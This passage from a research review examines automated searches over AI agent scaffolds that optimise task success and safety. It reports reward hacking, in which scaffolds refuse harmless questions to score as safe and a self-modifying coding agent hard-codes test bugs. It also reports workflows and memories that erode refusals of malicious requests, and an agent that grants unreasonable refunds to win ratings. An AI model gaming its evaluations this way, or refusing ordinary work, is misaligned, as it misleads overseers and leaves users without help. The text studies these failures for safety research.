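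Hypervolumes are also hard to compare between papers, because they depend on the reference point and on which scores are used. On MMLU, Rosser and Foerster report a held-out hypervolume of 0.543 for the scaffolds their search found. One of those scaffolds scored 84.0% for capability and 84.4% for safety on held-out questions, so it alone covers an area of 0.709 measured from the origin. Because this is larger than the figure for the whole set, the reported hypervolume was probably calculated from other scores or another reference point. It may still be useful for comparing fronts within that experiment, but not for comparing them with areas measured from the origin.

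### Should safety be an objective or a constraint?

The argument for a safety constraint is that some safety losses should not be accepted for any gain in task success. Under a weighted sum, enough task success can make up for any number of successful attacks. An operator who can tolerate only a certain level of risk wants a limit, and cannot use designs that exceed it, however capable they are.

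Yu and colleagues argue for treating safety as an objective rather than a constraint. A constraint rejects every design below the safety threshold but doesn't reward further safety above it. In their comparison of these rules on secure coding, the constrained search produced a design only slightly more secure than its seed. However, the Tchebycheff rule by itself did not beat the weighted sum on the share of tasks that were both functional and secure. They also object that a constraint turns the problem back into a search on one objective. Such a search finds a good design for one threshold but doesn't show how task success would change at others.

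Wang and colleagues set a hard requirement on usefulness and treat attack success as an objective to minimise. The requirement is meant to rule out scaffolds that look safe because they have stopped doing useful work, which their reproductions of published defences show can happen. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, CaMeL let none of 560 attacks succeed but completed none of 60 ordinary tasks. MELON also stopped every attack and completed three of the tasks. These are one team's reproductions on one benchmark, so both defences may do better elsewhere.

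Pareto selection alone would not reliably remove a useless scaffold that stops every attack. Only another design that stops every attack can dominate it, and until the search finds one, the useless scaffold can keep producing offspring. Wang and colleagues prevent any scaffold that fails the usefulness requirement from becoming a parent, but the designer model can still use its results as an example of what to avoid.

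The two papers disagree less than their terms suggest. Both keep reducing risk, and Yu and colleagues object to a threshold on safety. Maximizing safety subject to a minimum level of usefulness seems the better default, because the search keeps improving safety past "safe enough" and a scaffold can't score well by refusing tasks. The minimum does exclude some options. If the seed scaffold had a task score of 0.6 and the search accepted nothing lower, it could never use B as a parent, even for a user who would accept the lower task score for the extra safety.

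Noisy scores also complicate any hard limit. If the limit sits exactly at the seed's true level, chance alone will reject nearly half of the designs that are just as good as the seed. A small tolerance reduces these losses but lets some slightly worse designs through.

### When separate averages hide failures

Separate averages for success and safety do not show whether a scaffold achieves both on the same tasks. Suppose two scaffolds each write working code for six of ten tasks and secure code for six of ten. The first writes code that is both working and secure for six tasks. The second writes working code for tasks one to six and secure code for tasks five to ten, so only two of its programs are both working and secure. Both scaffolds score (0.6, 0.6), so every rule above treats them as equal.

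The share of tasks on which a scaffold achieves both goals is its joint rate. If the two averages are a and b, the joint rate must lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because a scaffold cannot achieve both goals more often than it achieves either one. For the lower limit, the scaffold fails the first goal on a share 1 − a of tasks and the second on a share 1 − b. If no task fails both goals, the scaffold achieves both on the remaining share, a + b − 1.

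The bounds can sometimes settle a comparison. With GPT-4o-mini, the seed scaffold of Wang and colleagues completed the user's task in 202 of 560 attacked runs and resisted the attack in 278, so it could have done both in anywhere from 0 to 202 runs. Their selected evolved scaffold completed the task in 219 runs and resisted the attack in 543, so it must have done both in at least 219 + 543 − 560 = 202 runs, which equals the seed's maximum.

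Yu and colleagues report the joint rate as their main result, but their search doesn't optimize it directly. Separate scores show the designer model which of the two properties failed, which a joint rate alone would not. Raising both averages also raises the upper limit on the joint rate and, once the averages add up to more than 1, the lower limit.

Some set-ups cannot produce a joint rate of success and safety. AgentBreeder measures capability on exam questions and safety on jailbreak prompts, so no single question tests both. MaMa measures quality in runs without an attack and safety in runs with one. Its score does not show whether a system gets any of its normal work done while under attack.

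### MOAE: a search for each query

In *MOAE* (September 2026), Jiang, Cai and colleagues applied the same ideas to a smaller problem. Their search keeps the scaffold, tools and base model fixed and looks for the best run for a single query, such as a request to plan a trip, rather than for a reusable scaffold.

The agent first carries out the query with a default policy, a short text with rules for planning, using tools, checking results and stopping. A program scores the run on three objectives:

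- The task score is the weighted share of the user's and the benchmark's requirements that the result meets.
- Trajectory quality covers how well the agent worked, including valid tool calls and claims that match what the tools returned.
- The risk score rises when untrusted content influences the agent's actions, its planning or its answer. Unlike an attack success rate, it also counts an injection that gains some influence and then fails.

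For each objective, including safety, the program picks a strong earlier run and gives a language model a diagnosis of that run's faults. The model rewrites the policy, and the agent restarts the query. The first run and two generations of three new runs make seven in total. The archive keeps the Pareto front, and the user's preferences affect only the final choice. The standard rule for that choice excludes any run that did worse than the first on task score or risk, then picks the one with the best trajectory quality, using risk and task score to break ties.

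The table gives average results on 180 travel-planning requests with Gemma-4-31B as the base model. Tokens are in thousands per request.

| How the final run was chosen | Task score | Risk | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run with the default policy | 0.748 | 0.304 | 57 |
| Best of seven independent runs | 0.816 | 0.280 | 392 |
| Search on an equal-weight sum | 0.792 | 0.207 | 399 |
| MOAE, standard rule | 0.844 | 0.208 | 397 |
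| MOAE, highest task score | 0.871 | 0.247 | 397 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.063 | 397 |

The three MOAE rows come from the same searches, so a user can choose a different trade-off without running a new search, whereas a weighted sum needs one each time the weights change. When Jiang and colleagues put half the weight on safety, the risk fell to 0.142 and the task score fell to 0.742.

Much of the improvement in task score comes from choosing among seven runs. Seven independent runs gained 0.068 over a single run, compared with 0.096 for MOAE. MOAE's advantage in risk was larger with Gemma, but with Qwen3-30B the independent runs ended with slightly less risk than MOAE (0.369 against 0.400). Jiang and colleagues say that the method's main value is in preserving a range of options, and that it does not perform best in every case.

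When the search runs separately for each query, lucky results are much less of a problem than in a scaffold search, because a travel plan found by luck is still a good plan. Errors in the scoring program matter more, because its scores determine which result the user gets. When Jiang and colleagues rescored the runs with an evaluator that the search had not used, the selected run stayed the same for 85.6% of queries.

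A scaffold search also does its testing only once, and later users just run the resulting scaffold. MOAE, by contrast, used about seven times as many tokens as a single run on every request, and it needs a working evaluator each time. It also carries out each task seven times. This is harmless for a travel plan, but an agent that sends emails or makes payments would need a sandbox for the trial runs.

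## Searches rewarded for task success alone

Many scaffold searches still reward only task success. *ActiveSaddler* (October 2026) describes a search in which the tasks the agent fails determine what to improve next. According to the paper's limitations section, the method does not check whether the resulting behaviour is safe.

These searches are the comparison case for any search that rewards safety. Without selection for safety, agents' safety could drift, rising in some runs and falling in others, or it could decline if the changes that raise task scores tend to make agents less safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that safety declines in agents that build their own tools. It gives three reasons: these agents keep gaining tools and almost never discard any, selection can remove the tools that support safety, and tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous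 together.

### AgentBreeder without a safety score

Rosser and Foerster ran AgentBreeder for 20 generations with capability as the only objective, using DROP, MMLU and GPQA in turn. They tested the resulting scaffolds for both capability and safety on 500 held-out samples. They also tested the best scaffolds from Hu and colleagues' 2024 search, which had also ignored safety. GPT-4o mini was the base model throughout.

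| Scaffold | DROP | MMLU | GPQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 70.4 | 80.2 | 35.2 | 31.2 ± 4.2 |
| Second seed | 64.4 | 82.6 | 38.1 | 17.8 ± 3.4 |
| Third seed | 69.3 | 81.2 | 39.4 | 55.6 ± 4.6 |
| 2024 search, DROP | 72.0 | | | 57.0 ± 4.2 |
| 2024 search, MMLU | | 80.4 | | 76.4 ± 3.6 |
| 2024 search, GPQA | | | 37.4 | 61.0 ± 4.2 |
| AgentBreeder, DROP | 72.3 | | | 39.4 ± 4.4 |
| AgentBreeder, MMLU | | 82.4 | | 58.0 ± 4.2 |
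| AgentBreeder, GPQA | | | 41.2 | 43.8 ± 4.4 |

Rosser and Foerster describe the change in safety as a modest rise. They conclude that leaving safety out of the objective does not push strongly towards either safe or unsafe behaviour.

The scores show no decline in safety and, if anything, an increase. All six evolved scaffolds scored higher on safety than two of the three seeds. The average was 34.9 for the seeds, 47.1 for AgentBreeder's designs and 64.8 for the designs from 2024.

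That rise may not mean much. The paper lists only three of the seven seeds here and doesn't name them, and their average is an unreliable baseline. The table includes a safety score of 55.6, while all seven seeds scored between 18.0 and 40.8 in the experiment that rewarded both goals, so something other than the choice of scaffold seems to have shifted the scores between experiments. The safety score also ignores usefulness, so a scaffold tuned to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter might score as safe just by giving useless replies to harmful requests.

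The search was also a weak test of how optimisation affects safety, because it barely improved capability. AgentBreeder scored 1.9 points higher than the best listed seed on DROP and 1.8 higher on GPQA, but 0.2 lower on MMLU. Rosser and Foerster suggest three reasons why gains are smaller with newer models: the models may have memorised some test questions, their higher starting scores make small improvements hard to distinguish from noise, and their training already covers the detailed reasoning that scaffolds used to add.

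Safety varied across the six evolved scaffolds even with no push in either direction. Their scores range from 39.4 to 76.4, far more than sampling error explains.

### Do two objectives improve capability?

Rosser and Foerster also claim that searching for capability and safety together produced more capable scaffolds than searching for capability alone. The raw scores of the most capable designs support this on DROP (79.0 against 72.3) and MMLU (85.2 against 82.4), but on GPQA the capability-only design scored higher (41.2 against 39.2).

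But the two experiments used different test samples, of 250 and 500 questions, and the seeds scored differently on them, so it is fairer to compare gains over the best listed seed.

| Test | Both goals: best seed → evolved | Gain | Capability only: best seed → evolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 → 79.0 | +1.0 | 70.4 → 72.3 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | 81.6 → 85.2 | +3.6 | 82.6 → 82.4 | −0.2 |
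| GPQA | 32.4 → 39.2 | +6.8 | 39.4 → 41.2 | +1.8 |

The pattern now changes, and searches with two goals score higher than those with one on MMLU and GPQA, and slightly lower on DROP. None of the gains is clearly real. Even the largest, 6.8 points, has a margin of error of about 8 points if the errors in the two scores are independent.

Rosser and Foerster's explanation is that a second test gives selection a clearer signal. This is possible, but the two kinds of run also differed in other ways. The capability-only runs bred from one design per group and lacked the safety instructions for mutation. One of those instructions has agents check each other's answers for accuracy, which could plausibly help on exam questions. The experiment can't separate these causes. It gives some evidence that adding a safety objective did not reduce capability much, but it doesn't establish that the second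 objective helped.

### Secure coding with functional tests only

Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on agents that write code. They used Meta-Harness, an existing search program in which the designer model summarises earlier results and rewrites the whole scaffold. They rewarded the search only for code that passed functional tests. Gemini 3.6 Flash was both the designer model and the base model. They measured security on the search tasks and on two held-out sets, one familiar and one unfamiliar. In SecRepoBench, the familiar set contains crash types that also occur in the search tasks, and the unfamiliar set contains other types.

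Each cell gives the percentage for the starting scaffold, then for the evolved one.

| Tasks | SecRepoBench functionality | SecRepoBench security | BaxBench functionality | BaxBench security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | 66.7 → 73.3 | 56.7 → 60.0 | 60.7 → 71.4 | 50.0 → 53.6 |
| Held out, familiar | 73.3 → 73.3 | 66.7 → 60.0 | 62.4 → 64.3 | 50.0 → 53.6 |
| Held out, unfamiliar | 70.0 → 70.0 | 46.7 → 43.3 | 57.1 → 60.7 | 46.4 → 39.3 |

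In both benchmarks, security rose slightly on the tasks used in the search but fell on unfamiliar tasks, by 3.4 points in one benchmark and 7.1 in the other. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents optimised for one objective get worse on the other in a way that is easy to miss.

These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. Each set has 30 tasks in SecRepoBench and 28 in BaxBench, so one task changes the score by 3.3 or 3.6 points. The number of secure programs changed by +1, −2 and −1 in SecRepoBench and by +1, +1 and −2 in BaxBench, for a net loss of two out of 174. Yu and colleagues report averages over three runs, which should reduce the noise somewhat, but nearly every average corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would seldom happen if the runs had differed. It seems safest to treat the figures as no more precise than single runs.

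They also explain why functional feedback might not improve security. An agent that sees only functional failures writes plausible code, declares the job finished and stops, with no feedback prompting it to add a missing bounds check. This is a good reason to expect no improvement in security, but a weaker reason to expect a decline, since the starting scaffold had no such feedback either.

Gains in functionality didn't transfer well in these runs. In SecRepoBench, functionality rose by 6.6 points on the search tasks but didn't rise on either held-out set, so part of what the search found was probably specific to its own tasks. Rewarding security as well does not remove this problem. Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold, on a combined score for function and security. It repeatedly produced scaffolds with the search tasks' bugs hard-coded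 into them, a form of reward hacking.

### A workflow that stopped refusing

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest fall in safety. The study used AFlow, a program that searches over workflows, the part of a scaffold that sets the order of model calls. Starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B, AFlow changed the workflow over 20 iterations, rewarding only success on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

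Shao and colleagues tested the first and the best workflow on 160 requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% (58 requests) to 5.6% (nine requests), and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The evolved workflow, which looks harmless, asks the model for three independent solutions and then chooses one in a final step. Shao and colleagues found that this step tended to prefer the more detailed solution. In one case it chose a program that carried out the malicious communication in full over one that only printed a simulation of an attack.

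A rough calculation shows how much the choice alone could do. Suppose each of the three attempts refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the final step picks any real answer over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This calculation gives a refusal rate of 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because the calculation treats the attempts as independent, whereas a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. Still, it shows how a step that helps with programming can weaken refusals without any malicious instruction in the scaffold. It also suggests that the damage depends on the base model. Under the same assumptions, a model that refused 99% of requests on a single attempt would still refuse 97% in this workflow.

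Telling the final step to pay attention to safety helped only a little, raising refusals to 13.1% and lowering attack success to 77.5%. These figures all come from one evolved workflow, one base model and one safety test, so they show that a large drop in safety can happen but not how often.

### Memory and tools

A scaffold can also change through its memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that it adds to the model's prompt. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate on the same kind of malicious-code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

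Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested memory much more widely. Their agents first stored experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then faced harmful ones. Attack success rose in all 21 combinations of seven base models and three safety tests, by 1.8 to 14 points. The combinations are not independent, because they share a memory system and much of their experience, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all of them.

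Zhao and colleagues also tested whether longer prompts alone made agents less safe. On harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 37% without memory, 51% with it, and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories. The content of the memories therefore matters. They attribute the effect to experience from harmless tasks, which shows an agent how to carry things out but never when to hold back. Retrieving more memories made agents less safe. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

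The decline was sometimes uneven. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, attack success rose early and then mostly levelled off, although it kept rising in runs of more than 800 steps. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and saw little change until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got worse. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

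The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could build a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, it could reuse the tool where a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In another test, six models had to spot malicious code hidden in popular software projects before turning them into tools, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. These are serious weaknesses, but neither test measured safety before the agents began to change, so neither shows that the changes made them less safe.

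### Drift or decline

For searches over whole scaffolds, the evidence fits drift in safety better than steady decline. AgentBreeder's designs were on average safer than the listed seeds, and secure coding changed in both directions, mostly by too little to distinguish from noise. AFlow's workflow is the exception. Safety also declined consistently as agents accumulated experience in memory, but that is a different process because no program compared rival designs and kept the best.

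The difference may depend on how closely the harmful requests resemble the rewarded tasks. AFlow's reward favoured complete programs, and the safety test then asked for malicious programs. The memory experiments likewise moved from harmless repairs to malicious code, and from harmless browsing to harmful browsing. In AgentBreeder, exam questions have little in common with jailbreak prompts, so habits that help with one may not carry over to the other. This explanation is a guess based on a handful of experiments. A direct test would evolve some scaffolds on exam questions and others on programming, then run both kinds of safety test on each.

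The loss may also be part of a general forgetting that isn't specific to safety. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents which kept adapting to new subjects steadily lost their earlier skill in algebra. Agents could lose the ability to refuse harmful requests in the same way, because the current tasks don't exercise it.

Even if safety shows no overall trend across scaffolds, a developer may deploy one that became less safe during the search. *ActiveSaddler* recommends repeated safety checks during optimisation and before release. Because a task-only search does not select on the safety score, selection does not inflate that score, at least until developers use it to choose between designs.

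## Searches rewarded for both goals on fixed tests

When a search rewards only task success, safety mostly drifts. AgentBreeder's main experiment tested whether selection could raise safety if it was made a second objective, a setting Rosser and Foerster call "blue" mode. They ran three searches of 20 generations each, using DROP, MMLU and GPQA in turn as the task test. In every run, the safety objective was the share of jailbreak prompts that a scaffold answered safely. They then scored designs on 250 held-out samples and added TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a check on helpfulness.

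In the published abstract, Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% "while maintaining or improving capability scores". A recalculation supports the safety figure, but the gain differed greatly between runs. Whether the capability claim holds depends on which designs one compares.

### Where the safety prompts come from

The prompts belong to the "attack-enhanced" part of *SALAD-Bench*. To build it, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) put harmful questions to a group of language models and kept about 4,000 that the models seldom refused. They then wrapped these questions in several kinds of attack, some written by people, some generated by other models and some found by gradient-based search, which produced about 240,000 candidates. They tried the candidates on all the models and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers most often.

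This selection made the test hard for the models of early 2024. Gemini's safety rate, for example, fell to about 20%. But it also means that every prompt uses a known attack, and no attacker adapts the prompts to a new scaffold. A good held-out score therefore shows that a scaffold can handle new prompts of familiar kinds. A scaffold might do this by rewording each question, which could disrupt the framing that makes a jailbreak work, without getting better at recognising harmful requests.

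### Rebuilding the 79.4%

The baseline for the headline figure is the safest seed, the general-principles scaffold, which answered 40.8% of the prompts safely. If a design's safety score is s, its relative gain is

(s − 40.8) / 40.8

The table applies this to the design that Rosser and Foerster chose from each run.

| Run | Safest seed | Chosen design | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
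| DROP | 40.8 | 86.0 | 45.2 | 111% |
| MMLU | 40.8 | 84.4 | 43.6 | 107% |
| GPQA | 40.8 | 49.2 | 8.4 | 21% |
| Average | 40.8 | 73.2 | 32.4 | 79% |

None of the three runs was close to the average gain, since safety more than doubled in two and rose by about a fifth in the other. With 250 prompts per scaffold, the gains on DROP and MMLU have a margin of error of about 7.5 points if the errors are independent, so they are clearly real. The GPQA gain of 8.4 points has a margin of 8.7, so it could be due to chance. The margin would probably be narrower if both scaffolds answered the same prompts.

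The baseline is fair to the seeds because the other six were all less safe. But the percentages look large partly because 40.8 is a low score. Even the safest chosen design gave unsafe answers to 14% of the prompts.

### Was capability maintained?

On DROP, which tests reading, the chosen design scored 62.0 and the best seed scored 78.0. The margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss. The design also scored 4.6 points below the single call (66.6), but that gap could be noise.

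The DROP run maintained capability in the sense that it found a design that scored 79.0, one point above the best seed. But a user has to deploy one particular scaffold, and the 111% safety gain came from a different design, whose reading score was a fifth lower than the best seed's.

The MMLU run did better. Its chosen design scored 84.0 on the exam questions and 84.4 on safety, while the highest scores among the seven seeds were 81.6 and 40.8. The 2.4-point lead on the exam is within the margin of error, but the design doubled the best seed's safety score with no measurable loss of task success, which is what a search with two objectives is meant to achieve. This is the strongest result in the experiment, as long as the design did not get its safety score by refusing too much.

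Rosser and Foerster also report that capability rose by as much as 21.0% on GPQA. This figure is unrelated to the 21% safety gain in the table. It comes from a different GPQA design, which scored 39.2 against 32.4 for the best seed:

(39.2 − 32.4) / 32.4 ≈ 21.0%

That 6.8-point gain is within its margin of error. The best seed scored not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so a small gain looks large as a percentage of its score. The design also scored only 57.6 on the helpfulness check.

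The summary figures of "up to 110.7%" for safety and "up to 21.0%" for capability therefore come from two designs in separate runs, and no single scaffold achieved both.

### Hypervolumes that do not match the scores

For the DROP run, Rosser and Foerster report a hypervolume (the area a front covers) of 0.391 for the seeds and 0.439 for the evolved designs. Calculating hypervolume from the held-out scores gives neither figure.

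The best seed scores were 0.780 on the task and 0.408 on safety. Measured from the origin, the seeds' front must fit inside a rectangle with those sides:

0.780 × 0.408 ≈ 0.318

The individual seed scores give an area of about 0.31, but the reported area is 0.391, which is larger than the whole rectangle. For the evolved designs, the reported area is smaller than the scores imply, as it was on MMLU. The chosen design alone covers 0.620 × 0.860 ≈ 0.533, but the area reported for the entire front is 0.439.

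A different reference point cannot explain both mismatches, because a point below the origin would enlarge both areas and a point above it would shrink both. In the experiment that rewarded unsafe answers, the published seed scores reproduce the reported hypervolume of 0.573 when measured from the origin. The blue hypervolumes therefore probably also use the origin but come from different scores.

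The mismatched scores may well come from the search itself, since Rosser and Foerster's conference slides plot each run's scores on validation samples. Those samples contained equal numbers of task questions that the single call had passed and failed. If the safety prompts were balanced the same way, the seeds would look safer during the search than on ordinary prompts, and scaffolds in general would look less capable at reading. This is a guess, but it could explain both mismatches.

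The DROP front improved by either calculation, but it is unclear by how much. The reported hypervolume grew by 12%, while the hypervolume calculated from held-out scores grew from about 0.31 to at least 0.53. The reported hypervolumes are therefore poor evidence of how large the gain is on new questions.

### Refusal as reward hacking

One evolved design scored 95.2 ± 2.4 on safety, higher than any of the chosen designs, but 49.6 on TruthfulQA. Rosser and Foerster describe this as a 43% decrease in helpfulness. If that percentage is relative, like the others they report, the comparison score was about 87.

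They found that such scaffolds answered any question outside their domain with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". This is reward hacking, because the scaffold scores well on the safety test without learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The test rewards this behaviour because all its questions are meant to be harmful. Li and colleagues used a model that scores harmfulness to filter out harmless questions when they built the base set. That makes sense for a safety test, but it means that a refusal never costs anything. Suppose someone altered the safest seed so that it refused a random share r of all prompts, whatever they contained, and otherwise behaved as before. Its expected safety score would be

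r + (1 − r) × 0.408

With r = 0.92, the score is about 0.95, the same as the reward-hacking design's. With r = 0.74, it is about 0.85, close to the chosen MMLU design's. The MMLU design could therefore have earned its safety score by refusing blindly, though this does not show that it did.

A scaffold can answer anything that looks like an exam question and refuse everything else. Refusing an exam question counts as a wrong answer, but the scaffold can easily tell the two tests apart because the multiple-choice questions require a single-letter answer. This strategy loses nothing on either objective, so selection by Pareto front does not penalize it. Adding an objective helps only if the tests require the scaffold to be both useful and careful on similar inputs.

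*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) closes part of this gap. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A scaffold that refuses every question outside reading comprehension or graduate science should do badly on these questions.

The test is an odd measure of helpfulness, though, because its original form counts "No comment" as a truthful answer, so a model that gave only that answer would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore scored separately whether answers were informative. They also made a multiple-choice version, in which a refusal selects none of the options. Rosser and Foerster do not state which version they used, but the refusing design's low score suggests that their version penalised refusals.

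Even then, a good score would not prove that a scaffold is helpful. If the questions were multiple-choice, a scaffold could detect the format and answer them while still refusing an ordinary request for advice. A low score may come from wrong answers as well as refusals, and the GPQA design with 57.6 could have either problem. A more direct check would count how often the scaffold refuses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

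Rosser and Foerster excluded the reward-hacking designs when they chose the best scaffold from each run. Otherwise the headline result would have included scaffolds that were safe only because they had stopped answering. The exclusion makes the reported gains more credible, but it did not affect the search itself. Helpfulness was not one of the two objectives, so a refusing design could be on its group's Pareto front and become a parent, and its descendants could inherit some of its refusals. Wang and colleagues' search guards against this by requiring usefulness.

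### What the safety instructions ask for

The seven safety instructions, out of 25 for mutation, ask for different kinds of change:

- An oversight agent judges how a decision would affect human well-being and whether it agrees with the constitution behind the safety score.
- A fail-safe returns a default output when the scaffold detects unethical behaviour or harmful patterns.
- Agents check each other's answers for accuracy and ethics before they settle on a final one.
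- Agents give clear reasons for their decisions.
- A monitor checks whether the agents' exchanges respect privacy.
- Restrictions keep each agent within its assigned role.
- The scaffold brings in a variety of perspectives to reduce bias.

The fail-safe is very close to the reward hack. A scaffold should return a default output for harmful requests, but if its detector reacts to anything unfamiliar, it will also give stock refusals to harmless requests. The safety test cannot penalise this oversensitivity, and may even give the scaffold a higher score because it misses fewer attacks. It is unknown whether the 95.2 design arose this way, but the search could easily have produced it this way.

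Each run made relatively few designs from any one of these instructions. About two thirds of the 200 new designs should come from mutation, and 7/25 of those from a safety instruction:

200 × 2/3 × 7/25 ≈ 37

That is about five designs per instruction. A good safety feature could still spread, because later designs inherit their parents' code and crossover can combine the feature with others.

### A design with no safety step

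The Optimized-Hierarchical-Expert-Panel, the 11-call design in which three experts debate a devil's advocate, contains none of these features. Its experts cover physics, biology and chemistry, the three fields of GPQA, so the design probably came from a search on that test. The code creates eight agents, but two of them, the moderator and one called "system", never call the model. The moderator only supplies a fixed message containing the question.

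No agent in the panel is assigned to judge harm. The devil's advocate looks for flaws in the analysis, and the validator checks the answer's format and logic. If a user sent a jailbreak, three science experts would analyse it as a problem in their own fields. The base model could still refuse at any of these calls, but the user sees only the validator's reply.

The structure could still affect safety. The moderator's message presents the jailbreak as a "task for domain analysis", which might weaken an attack that depends on its exact wording. The validator also reads the experts' analyses and the criticisms of them before it answers, so an expert's refusal might lead it to refuse too. But a detailed expert analysis might make a harmful answer easier to write. The code alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

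### What caused the safety gain

The blue experiment does not isolate which feature made the designs safer, because the evolved scaffolds differ from the seeds in their roles, prompts, number of calls and safety steps. The seeds are general reasoning methods rather than defences, so part of the gain might come from telling the model to consider harm. A useful control would add an oversight agent or a one-line safety instruction to a seed by hand. If that alone brought safety to 85%, the search would have contributed little.

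It is also unclear how much selection contributed. The designer model's prompt has a slot for a description of the safety goal, and the safety instructions push some designs toward safety regardless of their scores. A run with the same prompts and instructions but randomly chosen parents would separate the effect of selection from that of the safety measures the designer model would propose without it.

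*GRAFT* (2026) shows how to set up such a comparison. It examines crossover by changing only the information the designer model receives about the parents. The starting designs, search rules, repair policies and testing budget stay fixed, so a difference in results can be traced to that information. The same approach would work for AgentBreeder's safety features, removing one feature per run.

Such a study would need several runs of each version, and Rosser and Foerster made only one run per task test. Their three runs shared a safety objective, but the chosen designs' scores on it ranged from 49.2 to 86.0. GPQA may be harder to combine with safety, or the GPQA run may have been unlucky. Repeated runs on the same test would show which. Rosser and Foerster describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that cost limited the population sizes and the number of generations.

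The size of the gain also depends on the base model. GPT-4o mini had a lot of room to improve on these prompts. If a base model already answered 90% of them safely, even a perfect scaffold could raise its score by only 11% in relative terms. A scaffold might still help such a model against harder attacks, but the blue runs included none.

The blue runs also tested only agents that write text, so they give little evidence about which safety features are worth having once a scaffold controls tools. The instruction to restrict roles, for example, had little to restrict in these agents, but it could prevent real damage in an agent with access to files or email.

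## Comparing ways to pursue both goals in secure coding

In AgentBreeder, a scaffold could refuse every jailbreak prompt without lowering its score on the exam questions, because the two tests used different inputs. Meeting the two goals separately is harder in secure coding, where the same program has to pass tests of both task success and safety. Harmony Harness (Yu and colleagues at Google Cloud, Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, October 2026) compares several ways of pursuing both goals in this setting, all starting from the same seed scaffold.

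### Two tests for one program

The searches ran on two benchmarks. One, *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025), collects 318 places in C and C++ projects where developers had fixed a vulnerability. Each task comes with unit tests and a real exploit. The task descriptions don't mention security, so the agent has to spot the danger itself.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines 28 kinds of web application with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and security experts wrote the attacks that test the solutions. One of the applications is a calculator that takes an expression as text and returns the answer. The easiest solution runs the text as program code, which works for "2 + 3" but also runs any command an attacker sends. Secure solutions to this task were 15.1% longer than working but exploitable ones, compared with 5.9% on average across all tasks.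 A search that rewards only working code would not reward this extra code.

### How Harmony Harness makes a new scaffold

Harmony Harness keeps a current best scaffold for each weighting of functionality and security, starting with the seed scaffold for all of them. With five weightings, the weight on security goes from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and the rest goes to functionality.

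For each weighting, the designer model gets the current best scaffold along with compiler errors, failed tests and crash records from its runs. The weighting determines which failures count, so under a security-heavy weighting the designer model focuses on successful exploits. The model has to name a fault and quote at least 24 characters from the logs as evidence, and a program checks that the quotation occurs there. If the evidence still fails the check after a retry, the model edits the scaffold without the diagnosis. The model is also given the diagnoses for the other weightings and has to pick a different fault, because otherwise a generation tends to produce the same scaffold five times.

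The new scaffold then attempts the search tasks. Under the Tchebycheff rule, it can replace the current best scaffold for at most two similar weightings, so one strong design can't fill the whole population at once.

An edit goes into the general part of the code if it depends on a fact that an agent could find out while working, and the code must then look that fact up each time. An edit that depends on a grader rule no agent could discover goes into the part specific to the benchmark. Another kind of edit only moves misfiled pieces between the two parts. In a trial on six tasks, allowing these moves raised the best joint rate, the share of tasks with code that both works and is secure, from 83.3% to 100% in one setting and from 66.7% to 83.3% in another, a gain of one task in each.

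When the finished scaffold gets a task, a planning model reads the list of available steps and draws up a workflow. On 11 of 28 BaxBench tasks, the plan was to check the build, test the application's web addresses and audit its security in parallel, then make one round of corrections. Harder tasks got extra steps, some of which ran only if an earlier check failed.

### Nine results on the same 30 tasks

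Yu and colleagues compared the full method with other search rules on 30 SecRepoBench tasks. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| What the search did | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search (seed scaffold) | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Rewarded security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Merged a functional and a security prompt | 66.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Evolved two scaffolds separately, then combined them | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
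| Rewarded functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Alternated between the goals | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Full Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

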